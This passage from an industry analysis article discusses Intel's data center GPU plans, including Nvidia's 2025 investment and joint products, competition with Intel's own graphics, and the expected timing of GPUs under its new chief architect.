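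Intel can reuse the same matrix engines, memory controllers and video circuits in GPUs and custom chips, and a large order for one can pay for improvements in the other. But the two businesses need many of the same engineers, and Tan promised in January to give custom chips much more money and attention. He made no similar promise to investors about GPUs in January or July.

### Does the Nvidia deal compete with Intel's GPUs?

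In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy about 215 million Intel shares at $23.28 each, for a total of $5 billion. Jon Peddie Research's account of that quarter also lists $2 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank and an $8.9 billion funding plan with the US government. All three came when Intel badly needed cash. Intel's share sale in August 2026 raised at least four times as much as Nvidia paid.

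Under the agreement, Intel will also make custom data center Xeons with NVLink, which Nvidia will build into its own AI systems. For PCs, Intel will sell processors that contain a small Nvidia GPU die next to Intel's CPU. Intel told investors in October 2025 that these products would open additional markets and that the companies planned several generations of them, according to StatementDog's *英特爾 (INTC) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript with a Chinese summary.

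For servers, Intel's description seems fair. Customers who want dozens of GPUs connected by NVLink would not buy a PCIe card with LPDDR5X memory, so the custom Xeons take few sales from the D-series. Many of those customers would otherwise use Nvidia's own CPUs, so the custom Xeons bring Intel business that it might have lost. If Intel later sells a large GPU in complete racks, it will compete more directly with Nvidia systems that contain Intel's Xeons, though it would earn money from both.

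The PC chips are a bigger threat to Intel's own designs. Every processor with Nvidia graphics could have used a larger Intel GPU instead, and buyers of gaming laptops tend to prefer Nvidia. Intel may limit the overlap by keeping Nvidia's graphics for expensive machines and using its own in the rest.

This could also affect the D-series, because the Xe family serves both markets. TechSpot reports that Xe3P, the design in Crescent Island, will probably also be the basis for a coming series of Arc GPUs for PCs. Sales of PC chips help pay for the shared design and its compiler, and the chips give far more programmers a reason to test software on Intel's hardware. If Nvidia's graphics replaced Intel's in higher-end PCs, data center GPU sales would have to cover more of that cost. Intel has shown no sign so far of giving up its own PC graphics. In July, Zinsner presented them as a strength and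 the new handheld chips as a source of growth.

### Which GPU will be Demers's first?

Crescent Island was far along in development before Demers joined Intel, so he can't have influenced the hardware much. He may still have affected its software and testing.

When Intel announced Crescent Island, it also said it would release a new data center GPU every year (CRN, *Intel Reveals 160-GB, Energy-Efficient Inference GPU As Part Of New Yearly Cadence*). Nvidia and AMD already do this. Katti, who was running Intel's AI business at the time, has since left. Crescent Island is due in 2027, so the first real test of the schedule would be whether Intel releases another GPU in 2028. Intel's record isn't encouraging, because its 2023 plan to release a new GPU every two years produced none.

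The next chip could be Jaguar Shores, the successor to Falcon Shores that Intel is developing for complete racks. Reports from an Intel event in Seoul in July 2025 said it would use HBM4 from the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix. That would make it very different from Crescent Island, with fast, expensive memory and probably liquid cooling. It would also have to compete with the main AI GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Intel has not given a firm launch date or published any performance figures.

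Intel was already planning Jaguar Shores a year before Demers arrived, so he can't have started its basic design. But Tan's remarks to Reuters in February suggest that plans for the later GPUs were still open, and a new chief architect would naturally want to review any chip his engineers hadn't finished. Intel could change, delay or replace Jaguar Shores, as it has done with several earlier GPUs.

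The experience of Raja Koduri, the last graphics chief Intel hired from a competitor, gives a rough idea of how long a new design takes. Intel released a small laptop GPU about three years after he joined, its first serious gaming GPUs after four years and four months, and Ponte Vecchio, a very large data center chip, after a little more than five years. On the same timetable, Demers's first small GPU would arrive in early 2029, his first major one in mid-2030 and a chip like Ponte Vecchio in 2031.

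Those dates may be pessimistic, because Koduri's team had to build much of the Xe family from scratch and ran into manufacturing delays. Demers can start with working matrix engines, compilers and drivers. If he keeps most of them and mainly changes the memory system and the links between chips, a GPU in 2029 is realistic, and he could influence parts of a 2028 GPU. A completely new architecture would take longer and force programmers to rewrite their kernels again. Intel expects to make its own products on 14A in high volume in 2028, so the process should be ready for either chip.

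Demers reports to Kechichian, who was still running the data center group when Techzine quoted him in June. Both would have to stay several years to see such a GPU through to launch.
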